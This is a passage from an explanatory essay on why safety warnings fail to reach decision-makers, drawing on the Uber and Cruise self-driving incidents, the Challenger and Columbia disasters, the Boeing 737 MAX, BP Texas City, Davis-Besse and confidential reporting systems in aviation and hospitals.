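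The NTSB was more independent in its Uber investigation. It does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fear being candid. But the NTSB still depended partly on Uber's records, and Uber could not document how often supervisors had checked the videos.

### On the way up and on the way out

At Uber, safety reporting mostly failed between staff and management. Recordings of inattentive operators rarely reached a supervisor. Some complaints did reach the head of the unit, but Uber had not brought back the second operator by the night of the crash. At Cruise, senior leaders got the news overnight, but it did not get through to the regulator.

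The two failures need different remedies. An anonymous line to the leadership would not have helped Cruise, because its leaders already knew. Cruise needed someone outside the public-relations effort to check each report against what the engineers knew before the company sent it to NHTSA. Having to report crashes to a regulator would not have helped Uber learn what was on the recordings its supervisors rarely watched. Regulators face the same risk of omission when they rely on a developer's written account of an incident, as they will for frontier AI models.

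Investigators said less about incentives than the journalists did. The NTSB recorded that Uber wanted to run more test cars, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise was concerned about its reputation. Neither the consent order nor the Justice Department's announcement explains what the employees hoped to gain, and none of the official findings shows that anyone withheld a warning to protect a bonus or shares. The evidence for pressure from Uber's mileage targets and the chief executive's visit is plausible but comes from the press. Official inquiries into aircraft and spaceflight accidents have examined such pressures more directly.

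Cruise paid $1.5 million under its agreement with NHTSA and $500,000 to settle the criminal charge. The fines were probably small compared with the cost of stopping its driverless service nationwide after California suspended its permit. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).

The agreements required Cruise to improve its crash reporting, send NHTSA regular data on its operations and set up a compliance programme. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about its cars' behaviour to four of them. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The employees Cruise identified as responsible for the false report no longer worked there by the time of the criminal settlement.

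Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera that alerted the operator and her supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on and changed its software to account for jaywalkers. It also created a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and let any employee report a concern and request a halt to testing.

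Neither company kept its cars on the road long enough to show whether the reforms would last. Uber expected to finish its new safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor. NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise's cars after the company ceased operations.

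## How did deadlines and bonuses suppress warnings in spaceflight, aircraft manufacture and oil refining?

The official reports on Uber and Cruise contain little about deadlines or pay. Investigators of four larger disasters examined both much more closely, using internal documents and interviews with the people involved. Somebody had noticed signs of danger before each disaster, but the warnings failed for different reasons.

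### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, but cold made them stiff and slow to close the gap. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch.

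The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA managers, according to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The engineers said that the most soot had got past the seals on the coldest previous flight, when the O-rings were at 53°F. The forecast for the morning was about 26°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least 53°F.

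George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He later acknowledged that he may have complained about getting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch that could keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

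Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. NASA had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he had none. Suppose the engineers thought the joint had a 20% chance of failing. The shuttle stays on the ground if a launch requires evidence that the risk is below 1%, but it flies if a delay requires evidence that failure is more likely than not. OpenAI follows the first, safer rule when it treats a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out.

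Within NASA, Mulloy's boss decided not to tell the next level of management about the call. The director of his NASA centre heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was settled. The launch director and the two top shuttle officials did not hear about the concern, and the launch director later said he would not have launched if he had known. These officials also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on the boosters for six flights in a row.

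The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". But Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

### A chart that nobody drew

The engineers' evidence also looked weaker than it was. Someone on the call pointed out that a launch at 75°F had leaked soot too, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. The flights with damaged O-rings showed no clear link between temperature and damage, but the engineers had not compared them with the flights that had no damage.

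Investigators for the commission afterwards compared damage on colder and warmer flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

The deadline probably contributed to this failure. The engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, so they divided the charts among themselves and sent them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found errors that weakened the engineers' argument.

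### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing about one shuttle in 300 years of daily flights.

Some engineers were less pessimistic. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engines would cause a failure, while NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300. Rocketdyne's engineers may have known the engines better, but they were also judging their own company's product.

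The 24 successful flights that managers could point to were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was about a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. Over the whole shuttle program, NASA lost 2 of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure, without claiming to know which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

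Feynman also described how safety standards slipped. A common rule in aviation counts any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA first limited how long the blades could run, but set the limit at the point where one engine had already shown cracks. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Officials reasoned similarly about the O-rings. Hot gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, which would have no safety factor because the beam should not crack at all.

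The pressure to fly affected some parts of NASA's work more than others. Feynman praised the shuttle's software checks, in which a separate group tried to find faults as a customer would and treated every error as serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money.

### Why Vaughan rejects the simple story

In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules, including those on what to report to their superiors. She had first thought that managers under pressure knowingly broke safety rules, but changed her mind after reading the original records, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls her earlier explanation the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a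 rule if the benefits outweigh the likely penalty.

She explains the decision through the normalisation of deviance, which she traced back to 1977. When a booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of greater risk. They then analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and officially declared the risk acceptable. They judged the next damage by this new standard. Because many flights came back undamaged, there seemed to be no trend. Small steps that don't look reckless can still add up. For example, if engineers accept damage 20% worse than the previous limit each time, after ten rounds they will accept about six times the original amount.

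The commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had come to see the seal problems "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Vaughan accepts that the schedule mattered. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent, cheap flights that would bring in money from satellite companies. The engineers had growing doubts about the boosters, but stopping flights for long tests did not seem realistic. The pressure affected what they considered reasonable, so nobody had to knowingly put the schedule ahead of lives. She writes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but not a catastrophe.

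If she is right, harsher punishment would have done little, because people who think a risk is acceptable don't expect to be punished for taking it. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that her account reduces the launch decision to administrators following bureaucratic routine. This criticism is more convincing for the evening of January 27 than for the years before it. Normalisation explains well why flights continued after each case of damage. But that evening the experts clearly opposed the launch, and four managers left them out of the final decision. The managers may still have believed that the launch was safe, but they had heard the case against it.

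### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. It was roughly two feet long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

NASA originally required that the shuttle's external tank shed no debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and that NASA had noticed only four of these losses at the time. After a loss in October 2002, managers classified the problem as less serious than they had after earlier losses. They also let the deadline for finding its cause slip until after Columbia's final flight. The board described this history using Vaughan's term, "normalization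 of deviance".

NASA had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing the support of the White House and Congress if it missed the date. To meet it, NASA would have had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In monthly briefings for NASA's head, the station and shuttle programmes each typically devoted more than half of their slides to how many days the schedule had to spare. This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because managers could count days more easily than they could measure a growing risk.

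Several senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, but many employees said there had been, and the board sided with the employees. It called the date an "artificial requirement". The date had looked realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but it became harmful as delays used up the spare time and managers responded with holiday work, extra shifts and less testing of station equipment.

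Columbia was on a research flight and was not going to the space station. But NASA planned to refit it for station work as soon as it landed, and a serious foam problem would have delayed the next flights.

Engineers who studied the launch film could see the foam strike but not the damage. Spaceflight Now reports that engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military equipment might have provided, and that the board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to learn more. The head of the mission management team stopped the effort after finding no one with a formal requirement for the pictures. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted them, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

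The board noted that the engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. This time they needed the pictures to do it, so without them they also lacked the evidence to challenge the refusal. In 1988, when debris hit another shuttle, mission control had the crew inspect the damage immediately.

Managers also thought that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. If they had been right, pictures of it would have had little value. But the board later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had understood the damage early enough. Suppose there was a 10% chance of fatal damage and a 30% chance that a rescue would work. Taking the pictures would then have given NASA a 3% chance of saving seven people, in exchange for some extra work and a short interruption to the mission.

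### Boeing's certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed design flaws, Boeing's management and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors, and says Boeing cut costs to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but they had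 about 600,000 pages of records, many from Boeing.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down its MCAS software. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane, or $200 million on an order of 200, if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that emphasising MCAS as a new function would lead to more demanding certification and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

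Boeing also received warnings from inside its factory in Renton, Washington, where it assembled the planes. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, saw exhausted workers, late parts and jobs done out of order. In the summer of 2018 he recommended stopping the production line, as the armed forces would in such conditions. By his account, the head of the 737 programme replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board, but the board did not reply. The second plane crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the board.

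Pierson's story shows how Boeing dealt with a warning about production, but it is weak evidence about what caused the accidents. He did not work on the plane's design and did not know about the MCAS problem, and he told Boeing that he was not accusing anyone of deliberately endangering the Lion Air plane that crashed first. An airline mechanic had fitted a second-hand sensor to that plane the day before the crash, so the rushed factory work probably did not cause the sensor fault.

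Boeing also had a conflict of interest in certification. The FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's work on the agency's behalf, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey does not show how often anyone gave in to pressure, and the people who responded may have had more complaints than those who did not. But one case the committee found suggests why such pressure matters. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

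The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also noted that the FAA had opened two investigations of Boeing's certification programme, reportedly over undue pressure. Boeing later changed how it managed the certifiers. An expert panel that the FAA convened on Congress's orders reported in February 2024 that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through certifiers' pay and lay-off rankings. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture very differently, and that some employees doubted whether its reporting system would keep them anonymous.

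In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the certifier had found that the plane did not comply with the standards.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 contractors and injuring 180 other people. Many of the contractors had just come back from a lunch to celebrate a month without an injury that kept anyone off work.

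BP had been paying close attention to personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls, cuts and strained backs. It had paid less attention to process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment and depends on working alarms and sound pipes, among other things. Texas City had a low injury rate in 2004, although three workers died there that year. The rate counts a death as one injury, the same as a cut that needs stitches.

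The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the low rate had given BP a misleading picture. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reached the same conclusion in January 2007 after examining all five of BP's American refineries. BP paid for the panel's work, much as Cruise later paid Quinn Emanuel, but the finding embarrassed the company.

Suppose a refinery has 30 injuries a year, nearly all from falls and cuts, and a 4% chance each year of a major explosion. Better handrails and gloves could halve the injuries without changing the chance of an explosion. The refinery would have about a 66% chance of going ten years without an explosion, so its managers could watch the injury rate fall for a decade and reasonably think the whole site was becoming safer.

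In the five years before the explosion at the BP refinery, the pressure or liquid level was abnormally high in most of the tower's start-ups, but the refinery did not investigate these events as near misses. Two months before the explosion, consultants who surveyed the workforce reported that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe. The Chemical Safety Board found that managers had not encouraged workers to report safety problems and that some workers feared retaliation if they did. It also blamed cost cuts and production pressure from BP's top executives. The company's safety campaigns and rewards focused on personal injuries, so a manager could earn credit for safety while the equipment deteriorated.

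### Paying people not to get hurt

A bonus for a low injury rate can also make the rate less accurate. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $500 if nobody reports an injury for three months. A worker who sprains his wrist in the last week can report it and lose $500, or say nothing and see his own doctor. His report would also cost his 19 colleagues a total of $9,500. Even if he doesn't care about his own bonus, he may not want to be responsible for his colleagues losing theirs.

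In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury or illness. Several experts and industry officials told the office that these rewards could discourage reporting. But it found only two studies that had tested the effect of safety incentives on reporting, and neither found a relationship. Unreported injuries are hard to study because researchers need a second source, such as medical records, to find them.

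Criminal cases provide more direct evidence that bonuses can lead to false reports. In 2013 a court sentenced Walter Cardin, a former safety manager at the construction company Shaw Group, to six and a half years in prison for hiding injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, at nuclear plants in Tennessee and Alabama. The false figures had helped Shaw collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. One case can't show how common this kind of fraud is.

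A company can reward safety without encouraging silence, for example by paying workers who report hazards or suggest repairs. It can also compare reported minor injuries with events that are hard to hide, such as fires and deaths. If reported minor injuries fall sharply while fires and deaths do not, workers may have stopped reporting, or the company may be preventing only the small accidents.

### Different failures, different remedies

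Before the shuttle disasters, NASA's managers were worried about flight schedules, budgets and support in Washington. Bonuses for low injury numbers played no part in the disasters, and the official accounts do not say that any manager expected a personal payment for launching on time, so changing their pay would probably have done little. At Texas City, by contrast, BP could have measured the condition of its equipment and tied bonuses to it.

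Thiokol's engineers had already warned about the seals when their managers changed the recommendation. The engineers needed a rule that any doubt about the seals would stop the launch, and a way to tell NASA's top officials that they still objected. Columbia's engineers lacked the evidence to make their case, so the power to order the pictures themselves would have helped them more. Boeing's certifiers could examine the planes, but the company they were checking controlled their careers. They needed protection for their pay and jobs, and a confidential way to report pressure might also have helped.

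All of these inquiries followed a disaster, which makes the ignored warnings look more obvious than they did at the time. Hindsight could not have influenced the answers to Boeing's survey, though, because the company had them almost two years before the first crash.

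## How do aviation, nuclear power and medicine get people to report problems?

An inquiry can start only after something has gone badly wrong. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals also collect reports of smaller mistakes and near misses, often from the people who made the mistakes. Those people have obvious reasons to keep quiet, which regulators have tried to remove in several ways.

### Why pilots write to NASA

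On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the airline had no way to warn other airlines, according to *ASRS*, a NASA paper on confidential reporting.

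The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but it realised that few pilots would admit breaking rules to the agency that punishes them for it. It asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, mostly with the FAA's money.

Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. The sender's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process the report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one of them may phone the sender about anything unclear, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous from the start. NASA then time-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove other identifying details, add selected reports to a public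 database and destroy the originals.

The receipt is valuable because it can save a pilot from a penalty. Suppose she misreads a chart and flies into restricted airspace. The FAA will not ask NASA for her report or use it against her, but it may find out about the flight from radar. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency may still rule that she broke the law, but will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

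- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in pay, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will discover her violation on its own. Filing a report is then worth $1,000 to her on average, and the form takes about half an hour. Legal exposure usually discourages people from putting problems in writing, but here a written record makes her safer. But waiving the penalty gives her no extra reason to report a hazard that involves no violation of her own, such as a confusing runway sign.

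NASA keeps the names of people who send in reports confidential, except when they report crimes or accidents. It passes crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the confidentiality of other reports while NASA has been in charge.

NASA received about 400 aviation safety reports a month in the early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. It received 9,881 in April 2026, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). In a September 2025 filing, NASA estimated that about 85% of the reports it receives come through airlines' own reporting programmes. It also estimated that processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, which is roughly $24 a report.

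The airlines' programmes can produce remedies that suit a particular company. But NASA's paper warns that worries about liability can distort internal investigations, and that managers may suppress information that makes the company look bad. Sending reports to someone outside the company reduces both problems. Boeing's certifiers, by contrast, were paid by the company they were checking.

### Who decides what counts as reckless?

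The FAA's waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and the FAA decides which ones qualify. In the airlines' own programmes, a committee usually decides whether to accept a report. One member comes from the airline, one from the employees' union and one from the FAA, and they normally have to agree. An airline therefore cannot decide by itself that an expensive mistake was reckless.

A just culture needs someone to decide which acts to punish, because many cases fall between an honest mistake and a deliberate violation. If a mechanic leaves a bolt loose because she misread the required setting, almost nobody would want to punish her, but almost everybody would if she signed for an inspection she had not done on a part she suspected was cracked. The case is harder to judge if she skipped a second check because everyone on the night shift skips it.

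The psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in her position. Here the answer is yes, and punishing her would achieve little if the shift is too short for the check. But this test can excuse a whole crew that has gradually come to accept something dangerous, so managers would still need to find out why everyone skips the check and make time for it.

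European Union law on aviation reporting allows punishment for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Someone still has to decide whether a particular case of negligence was gross. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, argues that who draws the line matters more than where it is. A mechanic is unlikely to report that she skipped a check if the manager who wrote the night-shift schedule will judge her.

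### Raising concerns at a nuclear plant

American nuclear regulators rely more on protecting employees who speak up openly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began reviewing its protections in 1993. In a 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, it said it expects plant owners to maintain a workplace where employees can take concerns to their managers or to the NRC without fear of retaliation.

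Managers should also review the concern promptly, prioritise it according to its possible importance for safety, resolve it and tell the person who raised it what happened, according to the summary of the statement in NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment*. This last step matters because a quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet in the belief that speaking up would change nothing.

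The NRC normally expects employees to tell their employer about a problem before, or at the same time as, they report it to the agency. This gives the plant a chance to fix the problem quickly, but it is hard for someone who is afraid of her manager.

The policy statement describes expectations, while the ban on retaliation is a binding NRC regulation. The commission can fine a company that breaks the ban, but it cannot reinstate a dismissed employee. To seek reinstatement, she has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and show that raising the concern contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she can get her job back, along with lost pay and compensation.

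These are strong rights on paper, and the burden of proof helps her more than it would in an ordinary lawsuit. But she can use these rights only after she has lost something, and the case may take years. A pilot with a receipt from NASA, by contrast, knows in advance roughly what protection she has.

### Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to contain that pressure, held back the high-pressure water inside. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the cavity, which covered 20 to 30 square inches, by chance.

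Engineers had known for years that this could happen. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry judged it unlikely, because it expected workers to detect a leak long before it did much damage, and that the NRC agreed. Workers at Davis-Besse did see signs of the leak. They found rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid during the 2000 refuelling and recorded them in the plant's reporting system. Air filters in the reactor building also kept clogging with rust, and staff kept replacing them. But managers attributed the deposits to other, less serious leaks and restarted the reactor before workers had finished cleaning the lid.

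FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later blamed a focus on production and doing only the minimum that regulators required. The same focus on production affected its dealings with the NRC. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks at other plants, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling, the following spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but they agreed to let it run until February 16.

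The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. The commission's chairman rejected this and said staff had decided on safety grounds. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay.

The NRC's policy on raising concerns was almost six years old when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. The policy could not help much, because the deposits were already recorded in the reporting system, and a ban on retaliation does not make managers investigate a report. It also did not stop employees from misleading the regulator on the company's behalf. Davis-Besse needed someone with the authority to keep the reactor shut down until an engineer had seen the metal under the deposits.

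No one was hurt at Davis-Besse, so it counts as a near miss, but it was extremely expensive and the reactor stayed shut for about two years. The NRC reviewed 20 outside assessments of the plant, paying particular attention to whether workers felt able to raise concerns. It was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with the underlying problems.

### The hospital units that recorded more mistakes

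In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, set out to test whether better-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. Her study, published in 1996 and described in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their managers and colleagues, and 159 of 289 people replied.

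The investigators found more errors in the units whose staff rated their nurse manager highly, the opposite of what she expected. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors found per 1,000 patient days. The correlation between the error rate and the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the eight units matched exactly. The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

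Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed errors. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who said after a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

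The best evidence for her explanation comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, a correlation that could easily be chance in so small a sample. If good managers had caused more mistakes, the same pattern should have appeared in the charts.

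Edmondson studied only eight units and did not claim that the open ones were safer. She could not separate the errors people made from the errors the investigators detected. Her study shows that a low error count can come from frightened staff, but not how often this happens.

Obstacles other than fear also keep people from reporting problems. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later analysed Tucker's observations of 26 nurses at nine hospitals chosen for good nursing. The nurses ran into a problem, such as missing supplies or information, about once an hour. In 93% of cases, they used a quick fix and told nobody who could have stopped the problem from recurring. Most were too busy to do more, and many thought that coping alone was part of being a good nurse.

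### How much do hospitals miss?

Measuring under-reporting requires finding harm without relying on reports. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) used a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It first identified patients who had been harmed in hospital in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the events.

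If 14% of serious flaws reached the board (r = 0.14 in the earlier calculation), hearing nothing would lower the board's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.7%.

Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognised 61% of all the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may prefer innocent explanations, but if they are roughly right, a promise not to punish anyone would still leave most of the unreported events unreported. Staff also needed a clear list of what to report, which the inspector general recommended. Some of the harm came from known side effects of treatment, so the 14% reporting rate does not mean that staff hid 86% of their mistakes.

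According to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events" in the sample. Never events are serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body.

The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of 266 events, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear. Unlike the 2012 figure, the 35% also counts events that hospitals caught in ways other than staff reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. TechTarget's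 *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* calls the result an improvement on 2012, and it may be, but staff may be no more willing to report than they were ten years earlier.

Nursing homes have a clearer incentive to underreport, because Medicare uses their own reports of serious falls in its public ratings. An honest home can therefore look worse than a dishonest one. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital. The inspector general could check this using the hospitals' bills to Medicare.

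### How to read a report count

Suppose two hospital units treat the same number of similar patients and each makes 50 drug errors in a year. Nurses report 60% of the errors in Unit A and 10% in Unit B. The next year, a new manager in Unit B reduces errors and persuades more nurses to report them.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit B a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of errors | 50 | 50 | 30 |
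| Share that nurses report | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 30 | 5 | 12 |

A hospital director who sees only the reports will think Unit A is six times as dangerous as Unit B. A year later she will think Unit B has got much worse, although it has become safer. If she criticises the new manager for the increase, the nurses may well go back to reporting 10%.

She can correct this by having reviewers look for errors in the patients' records. Suppose they find 20 errors in each unit in the first year. Nurses had reported 12 of the 20 in Unit A, or 60%, so she can estimate that the unit's 30 reports came from about 50 errors. In Unit B they had reported 2 of the 20, or 10%, so she can estimate that its 5 reports also came from about 50 errors.

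The method assumes that nurses are as likely to report the errors the reviewers find as any others. If nurses and reviewers both mainly notice obvious errors, the estimate will be too low. It is also imprecise in small samples. If nurses reported 2 of the 20 errors the reviewers found, the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so Unit B's true total could be as high as 400. It could also be as low as 23, counting the 20 errors the reviewers found and the 3 others that nurses reported. The director would need to review many more records before ranking the units, but even this small check gives her reason not to trust the raw counts.

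Aviation's report counts need the same care. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, surely in large part because the pandemic grounded many flights. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, saw monthly reports drop from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's possible explanations included safer flying, the season and lower participation (AIN, 2025). AIN thought lower participation could be the likelier reason, because reports to other programmes had stayed high.

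ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* is more optimistic and describes the lower numbers as encouraging, though ACSF promises to check for "reporting fatigue". The ACSF (2026) mid-year review says that two problems, flying at the wrong altitude and coming too close to other aircraft, have made up 31% to 33% of reports every year since 2024. This stable mix is some evidence that the main risks are the same. But the mix would also stay the same, while the total fell, if people became less willing to report problems of every kind.

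Airlines can check pilots' reports against flight data, since onboard recorders log every approach that was too fast or too steep, whether or not the pilots mention it. Some also audit ordinary flights by putting a trained observer in the cockpit. The flight data doesn't show why a crew came in too fast, so airlines still need the pilots' accounts.

Serious events are often easier to verify, but they are rare. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* covers the most dangerous cases of aircraft, vehicles or people being on a runway when they should not be. These apparently rose from nine to 13. If the true average had stayed at nine, chance alone would produce 13 or more in about one year in eight.

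### Biased samples, ignored reports and immunity

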